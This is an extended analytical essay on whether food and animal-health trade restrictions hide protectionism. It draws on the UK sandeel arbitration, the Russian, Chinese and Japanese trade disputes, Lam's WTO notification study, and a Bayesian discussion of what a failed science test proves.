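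The EU also claimed that the closure discriminated against its fishers. The closure applied to all vessels, but the EU held about 97% of the sandeel quota in 2024, and the UK had not allocated its own share to British vessels since 2021. The UK therefore gave up almost nothing, while EU vessels stood to lose an estimated £41.2 million a year in revenue from English waters alone. The tribunal unanimously dismissed the claim, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025). The unequal losses are poor evidence of protectionism, because the UK had hardly any sandeel industry to protect.

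The EU did win on proportionality. The treaty requires each side to "have regard to" the principle of applying proportionate measures. The tribunal did not find WTO case law particularly helpful in interpreting this requirement. It said decision-makers must weigh a measure's likely benefits against its costs, though the benefits need not exceed the costs. They do not have to consider alternatives in every case, but doing so helps them check whether a measure is proportionate.

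Some seabirds have a high proportion of sandeel in their diet, and the EU proposed closing only the areas where these birds feed while raising chicks. British officials had considered some partial closures before their public consultation, but thought that vessels would fish harder in the areas still open. They did not return to the idea after the consultation, in which 98% of respondents supported a full closure. The EU's proposal was too vague for the tribunal to assess, which weakened the complaint. Vagueness had also helped the defending government in the Korean case, but there it was the government's own goal that was vague.

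The English closure failed for another reason. The treaty gave each side's vessels full access to the other's waters during an adjustment period that ran until 30 June 2026. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal found no evidence that ministers had considered the EU's rights in that period, or why the closure could not wait until it ended. The tribunal rejected the same claim against the Scottish closure. Scottish officials had noted the adjustment period in their impact assessment and compared a full closure with partial, seasonal and voluntary ones. That closure was also expected to cost EU vessels far less, at most about £4 million a year.

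The two sides disagreed about what the ruling required. According to EU Reporter (2025), the European Commission emphasised that the UK had breached its duty to grant full access and had to comply immediately. The UK Government said the ruling did not oblige it to reverse the closure.

On 13 May 2025, 15 days after the ruling, British officials advised ministers to keep English waters fully closed (UK Government, 2025). This time they discussed the EU's rights during the adjustment period at length. They argued that the closure could not wait because seabirds were declining and a severe outbreak of bird flu had left them more vulnerable. Officials can evidently add a consideration they had left out quickly and without changing their conclusion. But the UK now had to explain why it was acting before the adjustment period ended, and the EU could check that explanation against the evidence on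 seabirds.

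## Evidence from political timing and trade statistics

British officials had to explain why their sandeel closure could not wait two more years. Exporters also question a restriction's timing when it comes during a political quarrel, because they suspect the quarrel caused it. Russia stopped buying European pork in early 2014, while it and the EU were competing for influence over Ukraine. China tightened its checks on Norwegian salmon after a Chinese dissident won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. It has also suspended imports of Japanese seafood twice since 2023.

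People can argue endlessly over single cases like these, so researchers have also searched large sets of trade records for signs of hidden protectionism.

### Russia's ban on European pork

African swine fever is harmless to people but kills most of the pigs it infects. Lithuania reported it in wild boar near the Belarusian border on 24 January 2014, and Russia's veterinary service began restricting imports the next day. According to the WTO Appellate Body's *Russian Federation* (2017), Russia then refused live pigs, pork and some other pig products from the entire EU. It also imposed separate bans on Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and Estonia, the four member states that found the disease that year.

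Russia had political and economic reasons to want such a ban. Under Russian pressure, Ukraine's president had refused to sign a trade agreement with the EU in November 2013, and protesters filled central Kyiv that winter. Russia had also cut its pork tariffs when it joined the WTO in August 2012, which exposed its pig farmers to more competition. But the ban's timing fits the outbreak even better than it fits these events. Officials who feared the virus and officials who wanted an excuse would both have acted the day after the Lithuanian report, so the timing doesn't show which motive they had.

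The size of the ban is more revealing. Russia and the EU had negotiated veterinary certificates that required the whole EU except Sardinia to have been free of the disease for three years. A farm in Portugal therefore lost its Russian customers because of infected boar some 3,000 kilometres away. Russia argued that the EU-wide ban was not its own measure because the certificates had been negotiated with the EU. The panel disagreed and attributed the ban to Russia, which had chosen to apply the requirement.

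Article 6 of the SPS Agreement requires governments to adapt their measures to conditions in the region a product comes from, which may be free of a disease that exists elsewhere in the same country. Russia had accepted this idea before, when it agreed to the exception for Sardinia and when it signed a memorandum with the EU in 2006 on dividing territory into disease zones.

The panel found that by September 2014 the EU had shown that areas outside the four countries were free of the disease and likely to remain so. The EU had also shown this for parts of Estonia, Lithuania and Poland, but not for Latvia. Russia had no risk assessment for any of the bans. The Appellate Body left most of the panel's findings in place in February 2017.

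Russia's fear was still reasonable in one respect, because European controls did not contain the disease, which reached the Czech Republic in 2017, Belgium in 2018 and Germany in 2020. However, the disease had been circulating in Russia since 2007, and the panel found that Russia had not adapted its bans to the state of the disease at home either. The panel did not find discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, so its ruling did not establish that the bans were a pretext.

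In August 2014 Russia banned most European food, including pork, in open retaliation for sanctions over Ukraine, so it no longer needed a health reason to keep the pork out. In October 2017, eight months after losing the appeal, it extended the embargo to live pigs. This suggests that by then Russia wanted to exclude European pigs regardless of their health, but it proves little about January 2014, when there were no sanctions to retaliate against.

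### China's checks on Norwegian salmon

The Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese writer, on 8 October 2010. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government does not control its choices. China still froze high-level political contact with Norway. Over the following months, Chinese quarantine officials tightened inspections of fresh salmon, citing bacteria, drug residues and parasites, and held shipments while they waited for test results.

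Fresh salmon spoils quickly, so a slow test can have the same effect as a ban. Norway supplied about 90% of China's salmon in 2010 and about 30% by 2013. Chinese officials denied any link to the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, which was awarded in Oslo to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. They later also cited infectious salmon anaemia, a viral disease that does occur on Norwegian fish farms.

The disease had also struck farms in Scotland, the Faroe Islands and Chile. Yet China agreed to admit Scottish salmon in January 2011, three months after the prize, and Faroese sales to China grew while Norway's fell. These suppliers farmed the same species in much the same way as Norway. Differences in the fish alone therefore do not easily explain Norway's lost sales, though China could have had doubts about particular Norwegian farms.

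*Economic Sanctions and Trade Diplomacy* (Chen and Garcia, 2016) examines how traders got round China's controls on Norwegian salmon. Norwegian salmon exports to Vietnam rose steeply, and much of the fish seems to have crossed into China from there. If so, Chinese diners were eating Norwegian fish that no Chinese inspector had checked, and the controls did little to protect them.

Norway raised the matter in the WTO committee on SPS measures in 2011 but never began a formal dispute. The two governments restored normal relations in December 2016, and salmon exports recovered afterwards, although the disease was still present on Norwegian farms. The timing of a restriction's removal can therefore be as useful as the timing of its introduction for judging its motive.

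### China's first suspension of Japanese seafood

Japan began releasing treated water from the ruined Fukushima nuclear plant into the Pacific on 24 August 2023. A filtering system removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so the operator dilutes the water before releasing it. China suspended imports of all Japanese aquatic products the day the release began. The Asia Business Daily's *China Notifies WTO of Suspension on Japanese Seafood Imports* reports that China's notification to the WTO described "uncontrollable risks to public health and food safety".

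China was the largest foreign market for Japanese seafood and bought almost US$600 million of it in 2022, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan protests China’s Fukushima-linked seafood ban to WTO* (2023). Exports to China had already fallen by 23% in July 2023, before Japan released any of the Fukushima water. Chinese customs had stepped up radiation testing that month. The testing may have been a sensible preparation or a warning to Japan, and Chinese buyers may also have been looking for other suppliers.

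The official case for the ban rested on precaution. China Daily's *China stands firm in decision to ban Japanese aquatic products* quotes Zhou, a defender of the ban, who argued that uncertainty about long-term harm was enough to justify it. The argument had some basis, because nobody had released water from melted reactor cores into the sea on this scale over decades. But under the ruling on Japan's apple rules, uncertainty cannot justify a provisional measure if there is enough evidence to assess the risk.

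*More than two years have passed since the discharge* (Consulate-General of Japan in Hong Kong, 2025) reports that Japan's tests found no detectable tritium in seafood and that caesium stayed below Japan's food limit. Inspectors in Hong Kong and Macao, which restricted fewer Japanese products than mainland China, found nothing over their limits either. Japan has an interest in reporting such results, but the Hong Kong and Macao inspectors had no reason to favour Japan.

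China also tolerated comparable dangers. Its nuclear plant at Qinshan released about 143 trillion becquerels of tritium in 2020, more than six times the annual limit for Fukushima. China replied that water from ordinary reactors, unlike Fukushima's, never touches melted fuel. That is a fair reason to check for other radioactive substances, though Fukushima's filtering and monitoring were meant to deal with those. China's rules on fish were harder to explain. Chinese boats could fish in the Pacific near Japan and sell their catch at home, but Japanese fish were banned even if they came from the Sea of Japan, on the opposite side of the country from Fukushima.

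The two governments then agreed on a way to test the claim. Under a September 2024 understanding published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China and other countries could take their own samples under the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the same document, China described its suspension as temporary and precautionary. It later announced that its analysis had found nothing abnormal, and in June 2025 it reopened its market to seafood from all but ten of Japan's 47 prefectures. A provisional measure should end roughly this way, although this one took 22 months and was only partly lifted.

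### The second suspension and its state in late 2026

The reopening lasted less than five months. On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. According to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*, China demanded a retraction on 13 November, warned its citizens against visiting Japan on the 14th, and told Japan on the 19th that its seafood procedures were inadequate.

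The foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, gave more than one reason for the suspension. She said Japan had not supplied technical documents it had promised, China Daily reports. She then said Takaichi's remarks had angered the Chinese public, so there would be "no market" for Japanese seafood even if it arrived. If nobody would buy the seafood, however, the government had no need to suspend imports.

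The missing documents may have been a real problem. Japanese processing plants had to register again before they could export, and many had not finished. But China had opened the market in June with those arrangements still incomplete, its own samples had shown no danger, and scientists cannot test a complaint about paperwork.

China's other measures that winter make the safety reason less believable. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military applications to Japanese military users. This ban and the travel warning had nothing to do with food, and both were responses to the same remarks about Taiwan. When a government adopts a safety measure alongside several measures that have no safety purpose, they probably share a political cause.

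The suspension appears to have continued into late 2026, though its form is unclear. METI (2026), Japan's trade ministry, still listed the Chinese restrictions in June and said it would consider bringing a WTO dispute. In August, the Consulate-General of Japan in Hong Kong's *More than 3 years have passed since the commencement of the discharge* (2026) said Japan was still asking China to re-register its export facilities and to admit products from the other ten prefectures. Takaichi and Xi Jinping, China's president, shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen in November but held no talks. The Rio Times' *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (2026) could not confirm the ban's legal status and noted that the Irish Times calls it unofficial.

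An unofficial ban is harder to challenge. Japan would first have to prove that the ban exists, as the United States, Canada and Argentina had to for Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops. When officials stop processing applications, a panel has no law, risk assessment or stated level of protection to examine.

### What a coincidence can prove

Governments adopt so many safety rules that some will always coincide with diplomatic quarrels. Lam (2026), in *Backtracking Under Scrutiny*, counted 50,599 notifications of planned product and food rules to the WTO between January 2010 and August 2024, or about 66 a week. Anyone who looks for a new restriction in the week after a diplomatic insult will probably find one. To judge whether the timing is evidence of a political motive, a researcher would also have to count the quarrels that didn't lead to a restriction and the restrictions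 introduced without a preceding quarrel.

A repeated pattern is better evidence. The Nation (Thailand)'s *15 years on* reports that for 15 years China has adjusted its limits on Japanese fish according to the state of relations between the two countries, and that it usually lifts such restrictions after a change of government in the exporting country. But writers who compile such patterns tend to remember the cases that fit.

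A political dispute can also make officials sincerely more cautious. Importing countries rely on the exporting country's inspectors, and may stop trusting their certificates when relations worsen. Alternatively, the importing government may have ignored a real, long-standing danger to preserve good relations, and started enforcing its rules properly only after those relations soured. The decision to enforce them is then political, but lifting the restriction would bring the danger back.

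The date of a trade restriction matters mainly when the evidence of danger did not change at the same time. Russia acted the day after it learned of an outbreak in a neighboring country, and China's first seafood ban began on the day Japan released the water. Nothing comparable had happened to Norwegian salmon in October 2010 or to Japanese fish in November 2025. Even then, timing only helps to show why a government acted and cannot show that the product is safe.

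### Lam's study of planned rules

Lam, a doctoral student in political science, asked whether other governments can detect protectionism from the evidence accompanying a rule. Governments must notify the WTO of planned rules that could significantly affect trade. They can attach supporting documents, and other members can comment before the rule takes effect. The 50,599 notifications cover SPS measures and technical barriers to trade (TBT), the WTO's term for other product rules such as labelling and energy standards.

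Lam reasoned that since nobody can observe a government's motive, other members judge that motive by the evidence the government supplies. A government that supplies none seems to have no scientific case, while one that attaches hundreds of pages may seem to be hiding a weak case and also gives critics more to attack. Chinese officials have reported that other members "frequently questioned the technical details" of their rules when the supporting material was extensive. Lam therefore expected governments to retreat most often when they supplied either very little evidence or a great deal.

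They later modified 3,434 of the planned rules, or 6.8%, which Lam gives as about 6%. The rates form a shallow U:

| Pages attached | Notifications | Later modified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,292 | 7.1% |
| 1–10 | 13,763 | 5.5% |
| More than 10 | 16,544 | 7.4% |

The differences are less than two percentage points. They become larger when Lam accounts for protectionist pressure, which he or she estimates by dividing a country's imports of a product by its imports and exports combined. Lam assumes the pressure is greatest when this ratio is near 0.5, because local and foreign producers are then competing. At that point, the predicted chance of modification rises from 5.1% with 1–10 pages to 11.7% with more than ten, in the model that adjusts for a country's income and the year.

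Foreign comments also seem to make modification more likely. For Canada, the model predicts a 6.1% chance of modification without a comment and 10.8% with one. Lam concludes that scrutiny by other governments restrains protectionism even when no tribunal can enforce the rules.

The final regression complicates this conclusion. It estimates separately how comments work for different page counts, and for products under strong or weak protectionist pressure, with a ratio between 0.33 and 0.66 counting as strong. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of a comment on the odds of modification, meaning the chance that a government changes its rule divided by the chance that it does not:

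| Pages attached | Weak pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times the odds | 0.8 times |
| 1–10 | 1.1 times | Almost zero |
| More than 10 | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |

Lam emphasises the bottom right figure, which fits the idea that extensive documentation becomes a liability once someone objects. But if a lack of evidence exposes protectionists, comments should also have worked on suspect rules with no documents, and they had no positive effect there. The near-zero figure probably comes from a small group of rules that governments hardly ever changed. Some of these estimates are very uncertain, so the pattern may not appear in other data.

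### Whether Lam's measures fit what they stand for

Page count is a poor measure of evidence. The attached documents can include legal texts and impact analyses as well as science, so a 200-page statute counts as much as a 200-page risk assessment. The European Union attached 1,062 pages to one notification, and by Lam's count they repeat the same health concerns 753 times. Albania never attaches anything to its notifications on animal diseases, which probably reflects its habits or budget more than its motives. Longer rules also contain more clauses that others might want changed, which alone could produce more modifications among the longest notifications, even if no one suspected bad faith.

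Lam's definition of a modified rule may add to the problem. Governments file follow-up notices to report changes, but also to supply information or extend the time for comments. Lam counts a rule as unmodified only if it has no follow-up or if the follow-up just says that the government has adopted it. Taken literally, this means that extending a deadline is a modification, and long and controversial rules presumably get more extensions. The definition also misses changes that governments don't report to the WTO.

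The trade ratio has a more serious fault for detecting pretexts, because a successful barrier reduces imports. Before 1999 Australia imported no uncooked salmon from Canada or almost anywhere else, while its Tasmanian farms were beginning to export. Its ratio for fresh salmon would have been close to zero, which Lam's method treats as weak protectionist pressure. The ratio also leaves out domestic sales. If a country's farmers sell everything at home and face heavy imports, its ratio is close to 1, which also counts as weak pressure, even though those farmers have a strong reason to lobby for a ban.

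The comments come only from the European Union's TBT website, because the EU is the only member that systematically publishes both the comments it makes and those it receives. None of them concerns an SPS measure. The data also omit comments between non-European governments, so a Chinese rule that only Japan objected to is counted as uncommented. This probably makes comments appear less effective than they are, since some of the rules counted as uncommented changed after objections that Lam could not see. But the EU chooses where to comment and may prefer rules that it expects to change anyway, which would make comments appear more effective than they are.

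Even if its measures were perfect, the study could not identify a particular rule as a pretext. In the comparison with the largest gap, governments left more than 88% of the rules unchanged, and Lam's main models explain very little of the variation between rules. We also can't infer why a government proposed a rule from the fact that it changed the rule, because an honest regulator who has made a mistake should also respond to criticism.

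### Import refusals during a recession

Officials can also restrict imports through how they enforce rules, without announcing anything. In *Hidden Protectionism?*, Grundke and Moser (2019) studied shipments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused between 2002 and 2014. They found that refusals reduced developing countries' exports to the United States. The effect came mainly from refusals the FDA made without testing a sample, during the financial crisis and the years after it.

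This method is better suited to detecting a pretext than a count of pages. The crisis increased demand for protection, but it is not obvious why it would have made foreign food more dangerous. If inspectors had simply found more contaminated food, the increase should have appeared in refusals based on laboratory tests. Separating the two kinds of refusal helps to distinguish evidence-based enforcement from discretionary enforcement.

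The FDA may lawfully refuse a product that appears to break the rules, and it keeps lists of products and exporters that its inspectors can detain without testing. Past violations put exporters on those lists. *Reputation Matters* (Jouanjean, Maur and Shepherd, 2015) found that a refusal makes later refusals more likely, including refusals of the same product from neighbouring countries. A refusal without testing may therefore rest on evidence from an earlier shipment.

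The recession also coincided with serious food scares. In 2007 pets in the United States died after eating food from China that contained melamine, an industrial chemical. In 2008 melamine in milk powder killed babies in China, and the FDA began detaining Chinese dairy products. Exporters short of money may also have taken less care over safety. It would help to know whether the FDA became equally strict with American factories in those years. A regulator responding to new dangers would have some reason to inspect everyone more closely, while one protecting local firms would concentrate on imports.

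### Rulings that a government can appeal into the void

Trade statistics and political timing now matter more because the WTO's courts have weakened. The United States, which argues that the Appellate Body exceeded its mandate, blocked appointments to it for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). Because the Appellate Body has no members, a government can keep a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing to it, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void".

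Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's director of legal affairs has counted 25 appeals to the organization's non-functioning Appellate Body, four of them in the past year. In food and plant health cases, some losing governments have accepted the ruling and others have blocked it with such an appeal. Costa Rica lost a dispute over Mexican avocados in 2022 and let the ruling take effect. It won a case against Panama's restrictions on its fruit, meat and dairy products in December 2024, but Panama blocked that ruling by appealing the following month.

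Some members instead use the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that it had 61 members by March 2026 but had resolved only two appeals. The WTO's director-general argued that its main achievement is its members' promise to one another not to appeal into the void. The United States has not joined.

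Japan and China have both joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, so Japan could obtain a binding ruling on China's seafood suspension despite the paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body. Japan has not tried, which suggests that the paralysis is not the only obstacle. Japan lost much of its case against South Korea's Fukushima restrictions on appeal in 2019, after four years of litigation, and it may think that China will reopen the market sooner if Japan does not sue.

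Governments still bring cases. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new disputes between the start of the paralysis and October. The director-general told reporters it was a myth that the system had stopped working. Reform talks continued in late October, but Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) rated the chances of agreement as poor.

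### The committee's record

Lam counts only 113 requests for consultations and 24 rulings under the SPS and TBT agreements together. Governments have raised far more objections as specific trade concerns.

At the SPS Committee's meeting on 4–6 November 2026, the Secretariat reported on every concern members had discussed since 1995, except the new ones raised at that meeting. WTO (2026) counts 640 concerns, of which members had reported 326 (51%) as resolved and 75 (12%) as partly resolved.

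The number of resolved concerns depends on what governments choose to tell the Secretariat. For the 2026 update, the Secretariat contacted 39 members about concerns that nobody had raised after November 2024, and 25 replied. Their answers added 55 resolved concerns, about a sixth of the total, and 19 partly resolved ones. The other 14 members may have settled their concerns, given up on them or simply neglected to reply.

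The end of a concern suggests that the complaint was right only if the importing government dropped an unjustified rule. A concern can also end because the government explained a good rule, or because the exporter accepted expensive new tests or found other customers.

The committee is slow to resolve difficult concerns. Members raised 78 concerns at the November meeting, and 73 of them had come up before. The five new ones included Japan's delays in approving beef from Paraguay and Colombia's refusal to recognise Chile as free of bird flu. Nordot reports that Japan has used the committee to demand that China and Russia end their bans on Japanese seafood. China partially reopened its market in 2025 after the separate talks on sampling, but Japan's trade ministry still listed both countries' bans in June 2026.

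Still, the procedure is cheap, and it lets a government back down without losing face. Officials can ask for data, receive it and suggest a milder rule without accusing anyone of lying. A joint AI lab might want something similar for its own safety reviews. But nobody rules on the evidence, so a government using safety as a pretext can answer questions at every meeting for years and keep its restriction, as long as it can bear the embarrassment and the exporting country does not sue.

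## Whether a failed science test proves a hidden motive

In January 1998 the Appellate Body found that Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef lacked a proper risk assessment. In the same report it rejected the claim that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. These findings are consistent only if a government can fail the science test without having a hidden motive. Scholars still disagree about what the test is for.

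### Science as evidence of intent

Hoekman and Trachtman (2010), in *Continued suspense*, argue that the science requirement is a way to determine a measure's purpose. They imagine two trade negotiators who have agreed to cut tariffs and worry about cheating. The negotiators prohibit discrimination, but a government can still write a rule that looks neutral and mostly hurts foreigners. Judges would then have to decide whether the government acted in good faith. To give judges something easier to check, the negotiators pick a field where they expect heavy lobbying for protection and require every rule in it to have a scientific basis.

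A failed science test is plausible evidence of a hidden motive because a government that fears a disease will usually have some evidence about it, while a government that wants to help its farmers may not. WTO tribunals had already used indirect evidence of this kind. In the dispute over Japanese liquor taxes, the Appellate Body said that legislators' intentions were irrelevant, but that protective application could usually be seen in the "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of a measure.

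Robert Hudec, a trade law scholar, called the science requirement "post-discriminatory". He pointed out that discrimination cases concern a wrongful purpose, whereas a government can fail the science test through poor judgment. Hoekman and Trachtman replied that nobody in any science case decided by then had argued that the rule affected domestic and imported goods equally. The WTO also limits retaliation to the value of the trade lost, so a complainant gains little by suing over a harmless mistake. But this only shows that exporting countries sue when they are losing money, and an honest mistake can cost exporters as much as a deliberate barrier.

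Hoekman and Trachtman accept that a rule can harm foreign producers without any protectionist aim. When a government acts irrationally and its own producers benefit, they find it attractive to infer a protectionist aim, but they say this is "not the only possible inference".

They call the test weak, because a government may choose any level of protection and rely on a minority of scientists. Failing a weak test is more suspicious, since most honest governments should be able to pass it. A government also gains little credibility by passing.

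### A safeguard for tariff cuts

*The purpose of the WTO agreement* (Rigod, 2013) also argues that the treaty is aimed against protectionism, but it draws on negotiating history and economics. In 1986 the ministers who launched the Uruguay Round asked negotiators to minimise the harm that health rules did to farm trade. About half of American food imports faced a non-tariff barrier in 1966, and nearly 90% did by 1986. Such barriers can cancel a tariff cut. If a country cuts a tariff from 30% to 10% but then requires tests that add 20% to the cost of imports, exporters gain almost nothing.

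The first proposals for the SPS Agreement relied on common international standards, and nobody discussed compulsory risk assessments. Negotiators turned to science only later, when they realised that some governments would insist on stricter rules than the common standards, or would need rules where no standard existed. Rigod concludes that the agreement, like nearly every other WTO agreement, is meant to preserve the market access that governments have promised each other.

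In a later book, Rigod (2015) argues that WTO bodies should review domestic rules only when they harm other countries by manipulating the terms of trade, the prices of a country's exports relative to those of its imports. A large importer can do this because foreign sellers may have to lower their prices when it buys less. But a sincere ban has the same effect on prices as one with a hidden motive, so a tribunal that looked only at prices could not tell them apart.

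The history supports Rigod on why governments wanted the treaty. It is less clear what they agreed to do about rules with neither a scientific basis nor a protectionist aim. Europe wanted to take consumers' concerns into account, and a group of farm-exporting countries wanted to exclude them. Sandford (1999), in *Hormonal Imbalance?*, an early New Zealand critique of the hormones ruling, reports that one draft put "genuine consumer concerns" in square brackets, marking the phrase as disputed. The final treaty neither mentions these concerns nor rules them out. Rigod himself finds the historical evidence inconclusive on whether science was supposed to be the only justification.

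### A duty to regulate rationally

Hudec, like Neven and Weiler in their review of the Japanese apple case, thought that the treaty also condemned unjustified rules that were not protectionist. The wording supports him, because Article 5.1, unlike Article 5.5, does not mention discrimination or disguised restrictions. The drafters could easily have included those terms in Article 5.1 if they had wanted tribunals to look for protectionism there too. The hormones panel also noted that some of the treaty's obligations are meant to improve health in all member countries, a purpose unrelated to exposing disguised protectionism.

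On this reading, the science requirement can also help a country's own citizens. In *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization’s Agreement*, Prévost (2023) quotes Peel's view that having to respond to a risk assessment could make regulators state their objectives and justify their methods. Peel thought this would be a substantial improvement in many countries.

This reading explains the 1998 ruling most easily, because Europe could have been sincere and still have failed to do the necessary science. But Rigod may still be right about the treaty's purpose. Governments may have adopted the science requirement to stop protectionism and written it so broadly that honest regulators also break it. So a breach doesn't prove a hidden motive on any of these readings, though it may be evidence of one.

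### Whether tribunals can get the strictness right

In *Domestic Regulation, Sovereignty, and Scientific Evidence Requirements*, Sykes (2002) is pessimistic about the test however tribunals apply it. If they demand strong evidence, they will overrule governments that are sincerely cautious about a poorly understood risk. If they defer to each government's own scientists, they will catch very few pretexts. Sykes thinks the hormones ruling failed to combine a science requirement with deference to regulators.

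Sykes doubts that tribunals could rely on inconsistent treatment instead. His later paper, *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade* (2017), argues that comparisons between industries, such as beef and pork or salmon and baitfish, are largely unhelpful for identifying protectionism. The comparison with bait did help Canada win the Australian salmon case, but it was persuasive only because scientists could say which fish were more dangerous. A tribunal that compares two risks still has to evaluate the science, so it faces much the same choice about how far to defer.

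Robert Howse, another trade lawyer, had been more hopeful in 2000. In Rigod's summary, Howse argues that a duty to give scientific reasons can improve public debate about a risk and increase trust in the outcome, but need not determine that outcome. Citizens may decide to be stricter than experts advise, as long as they do so openly and after proper deliberation. Howse even counts the feeling of safety as something a government may legitimately provide. He warns that freer trade may not be worth the loss to democracy if technical experts can override such a decision by citizens.

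Howse's approach would let governments admit their political reasons, but the Appellate Body's rulings do not go that far. Prévost explains that a government may act on its citizens' fears only after science has shown some risk. A minister who honestly says, "Our scientists see no danger, but the voters do not want this food," will lose the case, while a less candid minister who commissions a study might win. The test therefore encourages governments to invent scientific reasons for political decisions, even when the political reasons are respectable.

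### Bans that rest on public fear

Prévost fears that too strict a test will also weaken compliance. Governments obey trade rulings largely because they think the system serves their interests, and they may stop obeying if tribunals take over decisions that voters care about. She notes that compliance has been a problem in two food disputes, over hormones and genetically modified crops, and that both concerned measures that reflected consumers' fears.

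Two cases are not much evidence. Any government would find it hard to repeal a ban that its voters strongly supported, and the pattern may reflect that difficulty rather than the standard of review. Europe kept its hormone ban even though the Appellate Body had relaxed the panel's test.

Sandford had the opposite worry, that the Appellate Body had made it too easy to disguise a restriction. He preferred the division it had rejected, in which scientists decide whether a risk exists and politicians then decide how much of it to accept. He thought subjective concerns could now enter at the stage where science was supposed to restrain them. He also objected that the Appellate Body had let Europe distinguish hormones given as medicine from hormones given for growth, although the meat contained the same residues.

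Yet Sandford saw little evidence that Europe was protecting its farmers. He thought the ban rested on consumers' concerns, and that such a restriction could be just as disguised as a protectionist one. He and Prévost largely agree about what moved Europe, but Prévost thinks the science test treats a sincere government unfairly, while Sandford thinks the government presented public opinion as science. Sandford's objection has some force, because disliking a food does not show that it is dangerous. But a government that responds to public fear is not cheating its trading partners in the way that a government protecting its farmers is.

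Sandford suggested that governments should meet such concerns with labels, so that worried shoppers could avoid the product. Labels work if only the buyer bears the risk, but they would not stop a plant disease from spreading from a discarded apple to a neighbour's orchard. Rigod reports that one delegate to the negotiations suggested that countries wanting stricter rules for political or ethical reasons should compensate exporters. Europe ended up doing something similar when it opened its beef quota after ten years of American retaliation.

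Sandford also predicted in 1999 that Europe would find a justification for its ban and that a second round of litigation would follow. Europe had told the arbitrator setting its deadline that it was entitled to keep the ban if it produced a better risk assessment. A government can thus fail the test and pass it a few years later with the same ban and the same motive, so the first failure may show only that it had not yet produced an adequate risk assessment.

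### How much a failure should change our minds

A failed science test is stronger evidence of a hidden motive if sincere governments rarely fail it. Suppose exporting countries contest 1,000 safety measures, of which 200 are pretexts, and that 80% of the pretexts and 30% of the sincere measures fail the test. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

On these assumptions, 400 measures fail, of which 160 are pretexts and 240 are sincere. A failure therefore raises the probability of a pretext from 20% to 40%, but the measure is still more likely to be sincere. Of the 600 measures that pass, 40 are pretexts, or about 7%.

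Now suppose that investigators find a second sign, such as an unexplained reversal of the scientists' advice, and that this sign appears in 60% of pretexts and 10% of sincere measures. If the sign is independent of the science test within each group, 96 of the 160 failed pretexts will show it, along with 24 of the 240 sincere measures that failed. The probability that a measure with both signs is a pretext is 96 out of 120, or 80%.

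The calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and is simpler in odds. The odds of a pretext start at 1 to 4. The failed test multiplies them by 80/30, giving 2 to 3, and the second sign multiplies them by six, giving 4 to 1.

The probability that a measure is a pretext depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 5% of contested measures were pretexts, the same two signs would raise that probability to about 46%. If half were, it would reach 94%. Two governments can therefore agree on all the evidence in a case and still disagree about the motive, because one of them distrusted the defendant more to begin with.

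The same arithmetic illustrates Sykes's dilemma. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other rows assume a stricter test and a more lenient one.

| Science test | Pretexts that fail (of 200) | Sincere measures that fail (of 800) | Probability that a failed measure is a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 190 | 560 | 25% |
| Moderate | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Lenient | 60 | 40 | 60% |

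Nearly every pretext fails the strict test, but so many sincere governments also fail it that failure is weak evidence of motive. Failing the lenient test is much stronger evidence, but 140 of the 200 pretexts pass it. A body that wants to identify bad faith should therefore prefer a fairly lenient test and combine it with other evidence. A body that mainly wants to remove badly supported restrictions may prefer a stricter test, but it should not then assume that governments that fail are lying.

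### Signs with a common cause

The jump from 40% to 80% depends on the second sign being independent of the failed test. This means that sincere governments that fail the test are no more likely to show the sign than sincere governments that pass, and the same holds for governments using a pretext. Real signs are rarely independent. An understaffed ministry may write poor risk assessments, treat similar products inconsistently and take years to answer applications. Public panic can also lead a sincere government to act before its scientists have finished and to ignore similar dangers the newspapers have not mentioned.

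If 30% of the sincere measures that failed the test also showed the second sign, instead of 10%, 72 sincere measures would show both signs, and the probability of a pretext would be 96 out of 168, or 57%. If the second sign merely restated the first, the probability would stay at 40%. In the salmon case, the Appellate Body corrected the mistake of treating a restatement as new evidence when it refused to count Australia's different treatment of salmon and other fish twice.

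Complainants also search for signs of a hidden motive, and the more comparisons they try, the less a single inconsistency proves. Suppose they compare the contested measure with ten other rules, and each comparison has a 10% chance of making a sincere government look inconsistent. If the results are independent, a sincere government has a 65% chance of looking inconsistent at least once. A pretext that shows the sign in 60% of comparisons will almost certainly do so at least once, but that is only about one and a half times as likely as for a sincere measure. If the probability of a pretext was 40% after a failed science test, finding at least one inconsistency would raise it only to 51%. A tribunal should therefore ask how many comparisons the complainant tried, as well as how bad the worst one looks.

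The most useful second sign of a hidden motive is one that incompetence or panic would be unlikely to produce. An example is an order to the scientists to support a ban that domestic producers had requested, but investigators seldom find signs of this kind.

### When a measure has more than one motive

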